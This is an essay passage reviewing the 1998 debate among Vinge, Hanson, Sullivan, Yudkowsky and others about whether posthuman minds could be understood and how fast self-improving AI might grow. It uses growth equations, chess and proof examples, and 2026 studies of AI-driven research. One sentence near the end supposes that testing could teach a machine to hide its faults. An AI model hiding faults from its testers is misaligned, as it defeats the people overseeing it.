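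Hanson also used "understand" rather broadly. He wrote that even very stupid computer intelligences can understand almost anything if people explain it in enough detail, and that Cyc, a program with a large store of hand-written common-sense knowledge, needs less detail than most. But a payroll program with every tax rule can calculate the right deductions without any idea of what a tax is. If that counts as understanding, people can surely understand posthumans, though not in the sense most of Vinge's readers would have wanted.

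Hanson also argued that even if one person can handle only so much complexity, humanity as a whole has no such limit, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. He suspected that the basic units of a future society might be simpler than human beings. A person could then understand that society better than its typical member did.

Groups usually manage this by dividing up the work. Two cooks who each know half of a recipe can make the dish together. An idea that depends on how its parts fit together is harder to divide, because someone has to understand all the parts at once, or at least a summary short enough for one person to grasp. Hanson's argument works well for systems that have good summaries, but part of the dispute is whether posthuman thoughts would have them.

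### What a universal computer can follow

Sullivan gave a reason to think there is no second threshold. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that, according to the Church–Turing thesis, can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given the right instructions and enough memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same instructions. So if a posthuman mind is a program on a computer, a person could in principle work through any of its thoughts.

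In July 1998, Hanson sent a link to Sullivan's essay to a subscriber who couldn't follow this reasoning. The subscriber had asked about a passage arguing that believers in "magical" superintelligence are inconsistent. They rely on the Church–Turing thesis when they expect artificial intelligence to work because a computer can do whatever a brain does, but then they assume the resulting machine will do something no universal computer can.

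In his commentary, Sullivan was answering Yudkowsky, who, as Sullivan recalled, had believed that superhuman minds might discover why anything exists at all. Sullivan imagined a being that found humanity's most advanced theorems obvious because they were wired into its brain. He wrote that dogs, like people, probably have a built-in sense of number. People, unlike dogs, have used abstraction to go beyond that sense and reason about infinite numbers, so he would not be very impressed by a being that grasped infinite numbers by instinct. He thought such a being would start further ahead and explore faster, but a broad-minded person with enough time and interest could still follow it.

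He compared this gap to the one between a Pentium processor and the much older 8086. Both run the same kinds of calculation, but at very different speeds. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence that human minds differed from greater ones in that way.

Vinge conceded much of this. He told Sullivan that he didn't expect superhumans to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers, although such things no longer seemed "starkly impossible" to him. His claim therefore doesn't depend on minds that break Turing's limit, and posthuman thoughts must be beyond human understanding for some other reason.

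Time is an obvious limit. If a computer carries out a billion steps a second, a person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 years to repeat one second of its work. If a posthuman mind used a million such computers, she would need about 32 million years. Sullivan's argument allows her unlimited time, but she has only a lifetime, and she would probably want to know what the posthuman is doing before it has finished.

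Another message from that July, apparently also Sullivan's, accepts part of this. The writer expected superintelligences to be bigger and faster than people but understandable, eventually even in detail. He granted that the detailed understanding "might be obsolete when it came", as if an 8086 were trying to break codes that a far more powerful processor changed every day, but insisted it would still be understanding. If people need ten years to understand a design and posthumans replace their designs every month, people will always be about 120 designs behind. Understanding that late could still be enough for a historian of technology, but it would be too late for an investor or a general to use.

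The same author thought Vinge's real worry was that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. Being wrong about which one comes true is a much smaller problem, which science-fiction writers routinely face.

A person with unlimited time could work through a thought and still not understand it. Searle, whose argument against machine understanding Vinge mentions in his essay, imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules for matching symbols. A woman who worked through a posthuman's thoughts on paper would be in much the same position. She could get every step right and state the conclusion without knowing what it was about. Many philosophers reply to Searle that the man and his rules together do understand Chinese. By that reasoning, the posthuman she was slowly simulating on paper would understand the thoughts, but she still wouldn't.

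People usually understand something by finding a shorter description of it. Someone can know that the Moon's gravity causes the tides without calculating the path of every drop of water. But some things have no short description. There are 10^1,000,000 possible lists of a million digits and far fewer rules that fit on a page, so nearly all of these lists can't be produced by such a rule, and the only way to know one of them is to have the whole list.

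A posthuman's thoughts would not be random, and a mind that thinks efficiently probably relies on short descriptions that it could pass on. This supports Sullivan's view. But Vinge may still be right, because a description that seems short to a mind that can consider a million things at once may be far too long for someone who can keep track of half a dozen. The theory of universal computers doesn't help to choose between the two views, because it doesn't account for how long a description is or how long it takes to use.

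### What insects know about people

In one of the messages from Finney and colleagues, Finney started from the comparison that posthumans are to people as people are to insects. He noticed that this is harder to interpret than it looks. Insects may not understand anything in the human sense, so their failure to understand people shows little. A fair comparison has to involve something insects can do.

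Finney argued that insects have a model of the world built into their instincts, which lets a butterfly find flowers, avoid predators and tell when it is hungry. He asked whether an insect's model, in the few terms it contains, predicts human behaviour as well as it predicts everything else the insect has to deal with, and he thought it did so reasonably well. Butterflies fly away from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived alongside people very successfully, often in ways that harm people.

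By the same reasoning, people could draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to appreciating the full power of posthuman thought. Finney suggested that Hanson's forecasts from selection and evolution might be such conclusions.

His examples show that a creature can survive without understanding, which is different from understanding a little. A louse's instincts lead it to warmth and blood, and they serve it well until somebody treats the infested head with medicated shampoo. The louse then dies without any warning that its instincts don't account for human medicine. The species may still do well, since other lice will have moved to another head in time, but most people planning for the Singularity hope to survive it themselves.

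Insects also had millions of years to acquire their instincts, as butterflies that were slow to leave when something large approached had fewer descendants. Humans have had no such chance to adapt to posthumans. A closer parallel might be the dodo, which had no experience of humans when sailors began visiting Mauritius regularly at the end of the sixteenth century, and was extinct within about a hundred years.

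People have one advantage over both animals because they can work out a model in advance and look for its gaps. Finney's claim was also modest. If even insects can predict something useful about people, then the strong unknowability claim could be false even if people are as far below posthumans as insects are below people. Anyone defending strong unknowability would have to argue that the gap will be wider than that.

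Vinge suggested something similar in his reply to Nielsen. He thought people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence, and might take it for another force of nature, like the zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. They could still learn its habits, as sailors learned the tides long before anyone could explain them. Unlike the tides, though, a posthuman might change its behaviour in response to what people did.

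### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge fairly restated Hanson's objection as the view that once a creature has human-level cognition, it can understand higher levels in some general way, though perhaps slowly. He offered only some points that inclined him to disagree, and he apologised for several of them because they depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, especially analogies with distributed systems, in which many linked computers share a task.

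He was right to be embarrassed, because anyone who argues that posthumans are unknowable on the grounds that they will resemble a distributed system is already claiming to know something about them. The same assumptions better support the weak claim. People most easily understand minds organised like their own, with one self that persists from day to day, and a mind spread over many machines might have no such self. It would then be harder to understand than a person, though how much harder would depend on the details.

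Vinge also said that a "more level-headed view" of superhumanity, close to Hanson's, had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He credited two big influences, one of which was probably Stock's idea of Metaman, since Sullivan noticed that Vinge mentioned it in his replies.

On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Vinge thought this fairly easy to imagine, because people are already like that to some extent. Most of what happens in a human mind happens outside awareness, and the self-aware part is probably small. He was amused that people cite some abilities they have no conscious access to, such as creativity, to show how they differ from machines.

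The result would be much like a human being but with extraordinarily good "intuition". In terms of Minsky's Society of Mind, a vast number of simpler agents would gather and compare information, and a top agent would make decisions based on what they sent up. The top agent might not seem much deeper than a person, even though the whole organisation would be far more creative and competent than any human.

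A person might get on quite well with Vinge's superhuman. She could ask it what it wanted and perhaps understand the answer. Asking how it had reached a conclusion would be less useful, because it might not know, just as people can't explain how they recognise an old friend in a crowd. People could most easily understand the superhuman's self-aware part, but most of its thinking would happen outside that part.

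Hanson accepted the revised position on 7 September, the day after the open discussion began. He wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge "for some reason" still liked to use the word. Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He granted that higher technologies might make possible styles of cognition "radically different from ours", and noted Vinge's suggestion about the size of the self-aware part before turning to the question of timing.

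Vinge and Hanson had agreed on a sentence that is hard to dispute because it says "less understandable" without specifying how much less. If taxpayers hear that next year's tax form will be less understandable, they still don't know whether an accountant will be able to fill it in. Hanson could take the phrase to mean that the future will be somewhat harder to see, since he had already said in his commentary that our view of it fades gradually and meets no wall. Vinge could take it to mean that we would understand that future only as well as a chimpanzee understands human affairs.

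Vinge defended only the weak claim, but he still leaned intuitively towards the strong one. He sent his message about the chimpanzee and the goldfish twelve days after Hanson's acceptance. Others on the list were also still discussing the question, and Finney reposted his essay on insects about three and a half hours after Hanson had declared timing the central issue.

### Teaching a machine's chess to grandmasters

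In 1998 nobody had a superhuman machine whose ideas people could try to learn. The one possible exception was the chess computer Deep Blue, but its strength came largely from examining enormous numbers of positions. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find out whether AlphaZero had learned things about chess that people didn't know, and whether people could learn them too.

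The researchers looked for patterns in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network that went with its choice of one line of play over another, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and dropped any that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples. Then they chose chess positions to illustrate the remaining concepts.

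Four leading grandmasters each looked for the best move in a set of positions without help. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is evidence for Hanson and Sullivan's view. AlphaZero found ideas in chess that humans had apparently missed over centuries of play, and some of the world's best players could learn some of them from examples. But the experiment was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that type of puzzle. A gain of 6 points is about one more correct answer in sixteen. The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, and a player can learn to choose the right move without knowing why it is right.

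The test on the weaker program limits the result more seriously. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts they could teach, so they reasonably dropped the ones that a weaker program couldn't learn. The grandmasters therefore never saw the concepts that would have been the best evidence for Vinge, and the study can't show that people can learn all of the stronger program's concepts.

Chess is also a favourable case for understanding a greater mind, because people invented the game, the rules fit on a page, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. AlphaZero may calculate further ahead and evaluate positions better than a grandmaster, but both are analysing the same board. With strong superhumanity, a mind would be better in kind than a human one, and it might have thoughts about things people have never noticed.

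### Proofs that people can check

A superhuman mind has more room to surpass humans in mathematics. Suppose a company publishes five hundred mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, all with machine-checked proofs. Every step in such a proof is in a formal language, so a simple program can confirm that it follows from earlier steps.

A machine-checked proof lets people rely on a result without understanding its proof. The checking program has no insight into mathematics. It compares each step with a list of permitted ones, rather like the man in Searle's room, and if every step passes, the theorem follows from the assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches the manuscript's, but that is usually far easier than following the proof.

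Mathematicians had a milder version of this experience in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer worked through. People could understand why those cases were enough, but many were disappointed because a long list of successful checks didn't show them why the answer should be four.

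A mathematician who understands a proof, beyond knowing that it works, can say which idea it depends on most, guess what would happen if an assumption changed, and use the same idea on another problem. Reaching that understanding takes time even when the proof is well within human ability. If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, one person would need about 19 years to understand all five hundred, while a hundred specialists sharing them would need ten weeks. This is Hanson's point about groups, and it depends on the model not producing another five hundred manuscripts by then.

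Manuscripts like these would be a poor test of strong superhumanity, because a model that wrote in the form of human mathematics would be writing for human readers. Even if people could follow these particular proofs, that would reveal little about a mind that had no reason to write for people. If the manuscripts were hard to follow, the reason might be their length or poor writing.

Even a long failure to understand something would be hard to interpret. Suppose a proof passes every machine check, but no mathematician can make sense of it for twenty years. It might involve a thought that humans can't have, or it might be that nobody has found a better way to explain it yet. Sullivan noticed the general problem in 1998. His thesis was that all undamaged humans, and any other conscious beings, can comprehend the same things, and he added the corollary that if he was wrong, he might never know.

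People who could not follow a machine-checked proof would still know that it contained something to understand. They would have no such assurance if a posthuman told them something equally difficult about how they ought to live, and they might not be able to tell whether it was wiser than they were or talking nonsense.

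## How fast intelligence could improve itself

People who could not follow a posthuman's reasoning might still learn a good deal by watching what it did, if they had time. Suppose a government needs three years to notice a problem with its machines and pass a law about it. If the machines double in ability every ten years, they will be about 23 per cent more capable when the law takes effect. If they double every month, they will be nearly 70 billion times more capable, and the machines the law was written for will no longer be in use. The government could correct a mistake at the slower pace, but at the faster one it would have to foresee the problem. Vinge told More that a slow transition "would be ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, but he expected a "superfast" one.

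### Hanson asks for a reason

On 7 September 1998 Hanson tried to work out why Vinge expected this. He took Vinge's comparison between natural selection and human thought to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking. He objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the previous hundred years "without much increase in rates of progress".

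Finney replied in a message that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking to make a difference. If their power kept growing, it would overtake that of all human brains within a few decades and eventually be millions of times greater. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and calculated that the economy might then double every two years, but he wasn't sure that this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario. Even so, an economy that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years. The same growth would take 150 years if the economy doubled every fifteen years, which was Hanson's estimate for the world economy at the time.

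Yudkowsky thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test without a specific model, such as a design for a particular AI. Hanson answered that he had hoped Vinge would supply the details and defend them, but would otherwise settle for a consensus that Vinge "hasn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis".

Hanson gave up the attempt on 16 September, in a reply to Vinge that began "O.K. Uncle", an American expression for admitting defeat. He complained that Vinge held "dramatic opinions" about how soon and how fast the change would come but would not elaborate on them, and he made the same complaint about Drexler and nanotechnology. Vinge had given a reason, the comparison with natural selection, but a growth rate can't be calculated from that analogy.

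Two days later Hanson called a calculation in Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" the closest thing he had seen to "a coherent argument for explosive economic growth".

### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky started from Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles about every two years. Human researchers produce those doublings. He reasoned that once computers can do the researchers' work, every doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The next doubling still takes them two years of thinking, but they finish it in one calendar year, the one after that in six months, and the one after that in three. The intervals halve each time, as in the earlier example of Vinge's superhuman designers, so together with the first two years they also add up to four years.

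In November 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The arithmetic is right, but factories would soon have to work very fast. After twenty doublings, the next one would have to take about a minute, including the time to make and install the new chips.

Hanson had written that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. That claim is too strong. If each doubling of the researchers' speed needs k times as much work as the last, it takes k/2 times as long, because they now work twice as fast. Assume the first doubling takes two years. When k is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and all of them together take four years. When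 k is 1.5, the total is eight years. When k is 2, every doubling takes two years, and when k is 3, the doublings take 2 years, then 3, then 4.5.

The growth equation from the start of the debate, X′ = gX^φ, covers all of these cases. For any φ other than 1, its solution is

X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ))

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before it. If φ is greater than 1 and the first doubling takes D years, X becomes infinite after

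D / (1 − 2^(1−φ))

years. With a first doubling of two years, the results are as follows.

| φ | First three doublings, in years | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.1 | 2, 1.87, 1.74 | Infinite after about 30 years |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 2, 2.83, 4 | Growth without limit, at a falling percentage rate |
| 0 | 2, 4, 8 | The same amount added every year |

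Yudkowsky's calculation is the top row. The dispute is about which row describes reality, and early evidence would do little to settle it. The second doubling takes 1.87 years if φ is 1.1 and 2.14 years if φ is 0.9. An observer would have to notice that difference of about three months to tell explosive growth from growth that gradually slows down.

### Whether each improvement gets harder

Hanson thought the improvements would get harder. In his commentary he described a common picture of the Singularity, in which an engineer redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter and then does it again. The engineer's intelligence explodes only if each further 1 per cent is as easy to find as the last. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so each further year of schooling eventually adds less to what a student can do. Factory workers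 get faster with practice, but by less and less.

Hanson also gave examples of intelligence that had already improved. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but at a steady rate. Engineers had better computers every year, which made them much "smarter" in practice, yet Moore's law kept to the same pace. He wrote that their design tasks got harder as their tools improved.

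Sullivan pointed out that Yudkowsky's loop already existed, since engineers used each chip to design a faster one. Nobody could design a modern processor on paper in two years, and perhaps not at all. Sullivan expected computers to take over more of the work, but asked, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

Hanson could not tell whether Yudkowsky's doubling time depended on the thinking power of all humanity or only on the power devoted to hardware research. He thought the record contradicted both versions. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the pace of hardware progress. The number of hardware researchers had also grown, but the doubling time had not shortened correspondingly. He wasn't sure of the numbers on this second point and asked, "Anyone have figures on this?"

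Good figures came two decades later, when the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips required about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Hanson had been right, since the industry had kept Moore's law steady only by adding researchers year after year.

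The same figure also supports Yudkowsky's argument. Chips had doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling needed roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before. In his scenario, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so even with 15 per cent more work, the next doubling takes less than 60 per cent as long. The intervals still shrink, and they add up to a little under five years instead of four. Chips did get harder to improve, but not nearly fast enough to prevent the kind of runaway he described.

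The weaker part of his calculation is the assumption that research needs only thinking. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage, so their figure includes laboratories and equipment, which do not double when researchers think faster. Suppose every new generation of chips needs six months of building and testing that no amount of thought can shorten. The intervals between generations then shrink towards six months but never below it. Computing power never becomes infinite, but it still grows a millionfold every ten years, far faster than people are used to. More relied on this kind of delay for his "Surge".

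In his replies, Vinge considered a more severe obstacle, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The most that a software system can achieve might rise only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Going from a thousand times today's power to a million times would then double what the software could do. Vinge imagined experts in 2050 using this idea to explain why human-level machines had never arrived, with a long series of failed software projects as their evidence, but he did not claim it was true.

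### An illustration of feedback

Yudkowsky answered Hanson within three hours. He said he had meant the passage to introduce the idea of positive feedback, and that it was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He wrote that recursive Moore's law did not describe a plausible situation, because nothing justified assuming an endless series of doublings or machines with exactly human abilities. But he thought the real process would be faster, and regarded the calculation as the least people should expect, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

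Hanson replied that Yudkowsky would have to defend the scenario against its critics before anyone could accept it as a lower bound. That seems right. Yudkowsky had ignored some things that would speed the process up, but he had also ignored the factories, which could make it slower than he predicted.

He believed he could produce an AI with greater scientific ability than humans within five years, given hardware as powerful as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later, because the machine would be a "seed AI", which can improve its own program. Each gain in intelligence would help it find more efficient code, which would make it more intelligent still.

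Whether this runs away depends on how much each gain produces. Let a first gain of one unit lead to a further gain of k units, which leads to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

so with k at 0.9 the machine gains ten units altogether and stops. If k is 1 or more, there is no limit. Yudkowsky called the stage at which k reaches 1 the "Transcend Point". Defining it does not show that any real program would get there. The AI researcher Drew McDermott later raised the same difficulty against the philosopher David Chalmers, noting that a series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum size for every step. That deals with the mathematics, but it leaves open whether real steps would stay above the minimum.

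Hanson asked why an isolated machine should find a long run of easy, large improvements when most human progress had come from many small ones made across the whole economy. He added that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen great insights, Yudkowsky should be able to write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. Yudkowsky had cited EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat, as one of the great advances. Hanson replied that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that people had already found most of the big ideas, and had gone on to collect small facts for Cyc.

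John Clark, another subscriber, asked what would happen if progress did need a billion small insights but machines found them at an astronomical rate. Hanson said he would need to hear why the rate should rise so much. Progress that depends on small insights can still be fast, so the need for many of them counts more against a lone program that rewrites itself overnight than against a large population of machines.

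### What feeds back into what

By December, Yudkowsky had a better answer to the examples of IQ and Moore's law, and Hanson quoted it to the list. In each example, Yudkowsky argued, the thing being improved is not the thing doing the improving. "The Flynn effect improves brains, not evolution", he wrote, and Moore's law improves hardware and design tools "but not brains". Since these improvements did not feed back into intelligence, he argued, nobody should be surprised that it had not exploded.

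Hanson called Yudkowsky's view a theory of a "magic something else". IQ scores had risen, knowledge had grown, and people had better ways to communicate and make decisions, but Yudkowsky counted none of this as an improvement in intelligence. He seemed to believe in some further quality that had not changed for ages and would be enormously powerful once someone learned to improve it. Hanson wrote that "maybe" this quality existed, but perhaps it did not.

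Yudkowsky's distinction rests on an ordinary bottleneck. If an engineer spends half her time on thinking that no tool can speed up, even infinitely fast tools will only double her pace. Every loop before 1998 included people like her. A machine that could also do her thinking would remove that limit, so the steady pace of Moore's law with people in the loop is poor evidence of what would happen without them. But removing the limit does not determine what happens next. In *What is Intelligence?*, an earlier message to the list, Hanson had suggested that being smart might consist mostly of knowing a lot and thinking fast. If so, minds that could alter their own hardware would get one big jump in speed, followed by diminishing returns once they had found the easy changes.

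Billy Brown, another subscriber, thought nobody could settle this by argument. If an AI raises its own IQ by 1 per cent, he wrote, the next 1 per cent might be 10 per cent harder, half a per cent harder, or no harder at all, and the only way to find out is to try. But he expected diminishing returns for anyone who kept improving a single narrow ability.

Chalmers objected to Hanson's use of the Flynn effect on other grounds. At three IQ points per decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years. That would take them well past any known human level, but Chalmers was asking whether machines could, within centuries, be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

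In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute in economic terms, as a question about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which rival curves it thought history had already ruled out. Hanson had asked him for much the same thing fifteen years earlier.

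### Hanson's own forecasts

Hanson did not believe that growth would always stay at its present rate. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, tried to state what an economic singularity would require. In his model, s is the share of capital that people use to make more capital, and i is the share of an investment's return that goes to the investor, with the rest going to others, such as rivals who copy an invention. The rate at which people discount the future is p, and the population grows at the rate n. On a standard assumption about how people feel about risk, the economy grows at the rate

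G = s(p − n) / (i − s)

Hanson set p at 3 per cent and n at 1.4 per cent, and assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that i was one half. For 1995 he estimated s at 34 per cent, which gives growth of 3.4 per cent a year. If s rises to 45 per cent, the economy grows by about 14 per cent a year, and at 49 per cent it grows by about 78 per cent.

As long as s is well below i, people's impatience limits growth. When technology improves, they mainly save more, and the return on their savings barely changes. When s gets close to i, they can save little more, and further improvements in technology speed up growth instead. By Hanson's estimates, s rose from 13 per cent of i in 1750 to 68 per cent in 1995. At that average pace it would reach i in about another 140 years, and he put the switch to fast growth roughly a century and a half away.

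Hanson thought a single technology was unlikely to bring it on sooner, because the technology would have to raise the return on the worst project anyone invests in, which would mean improving nearly every kind of capital. Almost free electricity would not be enough, he wrote, because most of what consumers pay for electricity goes to delivering it rather than producing it. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, later observed that computing power had improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence, because people have to find ways to turn it into things they value. A machine that could do almost any job would come much closer to meeting Hanson's condition than electricity or ordinary computers, since every investment project uses labour.

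The same month, Hanson gave the list a much earlier date. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy might move to a faster mode of growth within about fifty years and then double in anything from one month to four years. He had set aside the savings model and looked for a pattern in the past. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), which he first drafted in the month of the exchange with Vinge, applies this method to two million years of world production. He fitted three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Production grew about a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, and rose by a factor of a few hundred before the next period began.

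*The great cycle rule*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives rounded economic doubling times of 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. The economy therefore grew 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 67 times faster under industry than under farming. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every three to twelve weeks. At roughly the three-week rate, it would grow about 100,000-fold in a year. Each change of mode also took much less time than a single doubling in the old mode, so the next change could be complete in well under fifteen years.

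Hanson, the leading sceptic about speed, was therefore forecasting something very sudden by ordinary standards, but he still disagreed with Yudkowsky about its form. On 10 September he wrote that history showed sharp changes in growth rates, not in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not increase a hundredfold within a few years of their arrival. In his view, a new growth mode would start with the world as it was, and the whole economy would grow together, without "AI gods in a few weeks". The difference would soon matter little to a government that needs three years to pass a law, because an economy that doubles every twelve weeks would double thirteen times in that period and become about 8,000 times larger.

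Hanson said that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode, because it rests on very few changes of mode and nobody measured the world's production two million years ago. Others have fitted different curves to the past. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis that describes growth over the whole of history as faster than exponential, because the economy has on average doubled more quickly as it has become bigger. That corresponds to a φ above 1. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, studied productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They found that across many countries and periods it rises by similar amounts rather than similar percentages, which corresponds to a φ of 0. The results do not flatly contradict each other, since total output also depends on population and investment. But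 a forecaster who extends a curve from the past can get anything from an explosion to a gradual slowdown, depending on which quantity they measure and how far back they start.

### What AI has done for AI research

In 1998 nobody could observe an AI that did a large part of the work of building its successor. By 2026 this had begun to change, and people called the process recursive self-improvement. In METR's note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the nine economists who wrote a paper on the subject work through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. They want to know whether to expect an acceleration beyond the rapid growth of the past five years. They warn that people define the term in very different ways, causing a lot of confusion. Sullivan's engineer, who designs each chip with the help of the last, would meet a loose definition, so one has to measure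 how strong the feedback is as well as show that it exists.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent the singularity as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

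In 1998 Hanson asked for an argument "in standard economic terminology", and this is one. It also shows that a careful economic model can produce an explosion much like the one in Yudkowsky's sum. But the six years begin only once machines do all the software research, and the simulation cannot show when that will happen.

The article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports what Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has said about its own progress. Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding tool, and each person now produces about eight times as much code. These are a company's figures about its own product, and extra code is not always useful code. Even if all of it is useful, research does not speed up eightfold, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. If coding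 takes up a share c of the work and becomes eight times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/8)

If coding was half of the work, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and if it was a fifth, about 1.2 times.

AI would also have to take over the rest of the job, and there is some evidence that it is heading that way. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the longest tasks that AI systems could do at about 30 seconds of human work in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. He argues that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours.

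From 2022 to 2025 his figures grow by factors of eight, ten and nine, which looks like very fast exponential growth with no clear acceleration, though four rough numbers can't rule out acceleration. Clark also reports that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, thinks it not unreasonable to expect tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. That would be about seventeen times the 2025 figure, and stronger evidence of acceleration.

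Steady growth at the earlier rate would be fast enough to cause trouble for a slow government. If task length kept growing ninefold each year, it would go from 12 hours to more than four years of full-time work in the three years it took to pass the law.

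## Planning for a future that cannot be described

A government that takes three years to pass a law about machines that change every month has to write the law for machines nobody has seen. Bostrom argued in his 1998 commentary that if the world after the Singularity really is unpredictable, people have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. He took "Unpredictability" to mean that people cannot get knowledge of that world, not just that they have little of it. They could then never anticipate how a present act would affect it.

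### What a planner needs to know

Suppose a government has to choose between paying for research on safe machines and building a road. Let p be the chance of a good outcome if it pays for the research and q the chance if it builds the road, and let G and B be the values of a good and a bad outcome. Before counting costs, the research is better by

(p − q)(G − B)

If the chance of a good outcome is 50 per cent with or without the research, the research is worth nothing, however much depends on the outcome, and the government may as well build the road. If the research raises the chance to 51 per cent, it is worth a hundredth of the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. If a bad outcome would kill all eight billion people, that is equivalent on average to saving 80 million lives.

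The calculation doesn't describe the world afterwards. A patient can prefer a surgeon with a 51 per cent patient survival rate to one with a 50 per cent rate without any idea what she herself will be doing in twenty years.

A planner needs to know what counts as a good outcome. It is easy to tell whether a patient has survived an operation, but harder to tell whether Vinge's immortal has survived, because it grows until it has little in common with the original person. A planner could use a modest standard, for example that nobody dies or changes against their will. This standard leaves out much of what people care about, but planners who disagree about whether an upload is the same person could still agree on most of the standard.

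The planner also needs a basis for estimating the extra one per cent. Surgeons can use records of past operations, but there are no earlier Singularities to learn from, so the estimate has to come from an argument about causes. For instance, engineers who test a machine before giving it power have a better chance of noticing that it has the wrong goals. Such an argument can be uncertain, as long as it is more convincing than the arguments that testing would do harm.

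### Whether Vinge denied the difference

If the strong unknowability claim is true, people could not know about the extra one per cent. Knowing that an act makes a good outcome more likely is useful knowledge about the world after the Singularity, and under the strong claim humans can have no such knowledge. The research might still help or harm, but nobody could tell which. For every story in which testing catches a bad machine, someone could tell another in which testing teaches the machine to hide its faults, and there would be no grounds for preferring either.

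The weak claim doesn't have this consequence, because testing could still be a good idea even if progress became far less understandable than it is today.

Vinge was as inconsistent about planning as he was about the word "unknowable". In 1993 he wrote that people were free to choose initial conditions that might lead to less hostile outcomes. In his 2007 talk, he said that long-term thinking was almost by definition "an impractical thing in a Singularity future". In an interview recorded in March 2008, he told the technologist David Orban that he hesitated to talk about planning because people don't know what the most dangerous things are and can't picture the web of causes that makes something dangerous at a particular time. He thought this ignorance might reduce some people to "quivering inaction" and turn others into fanatics who wanted to suppress the technology. But he also said that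 if the transition took years, what people did would clearly affect the outcome.

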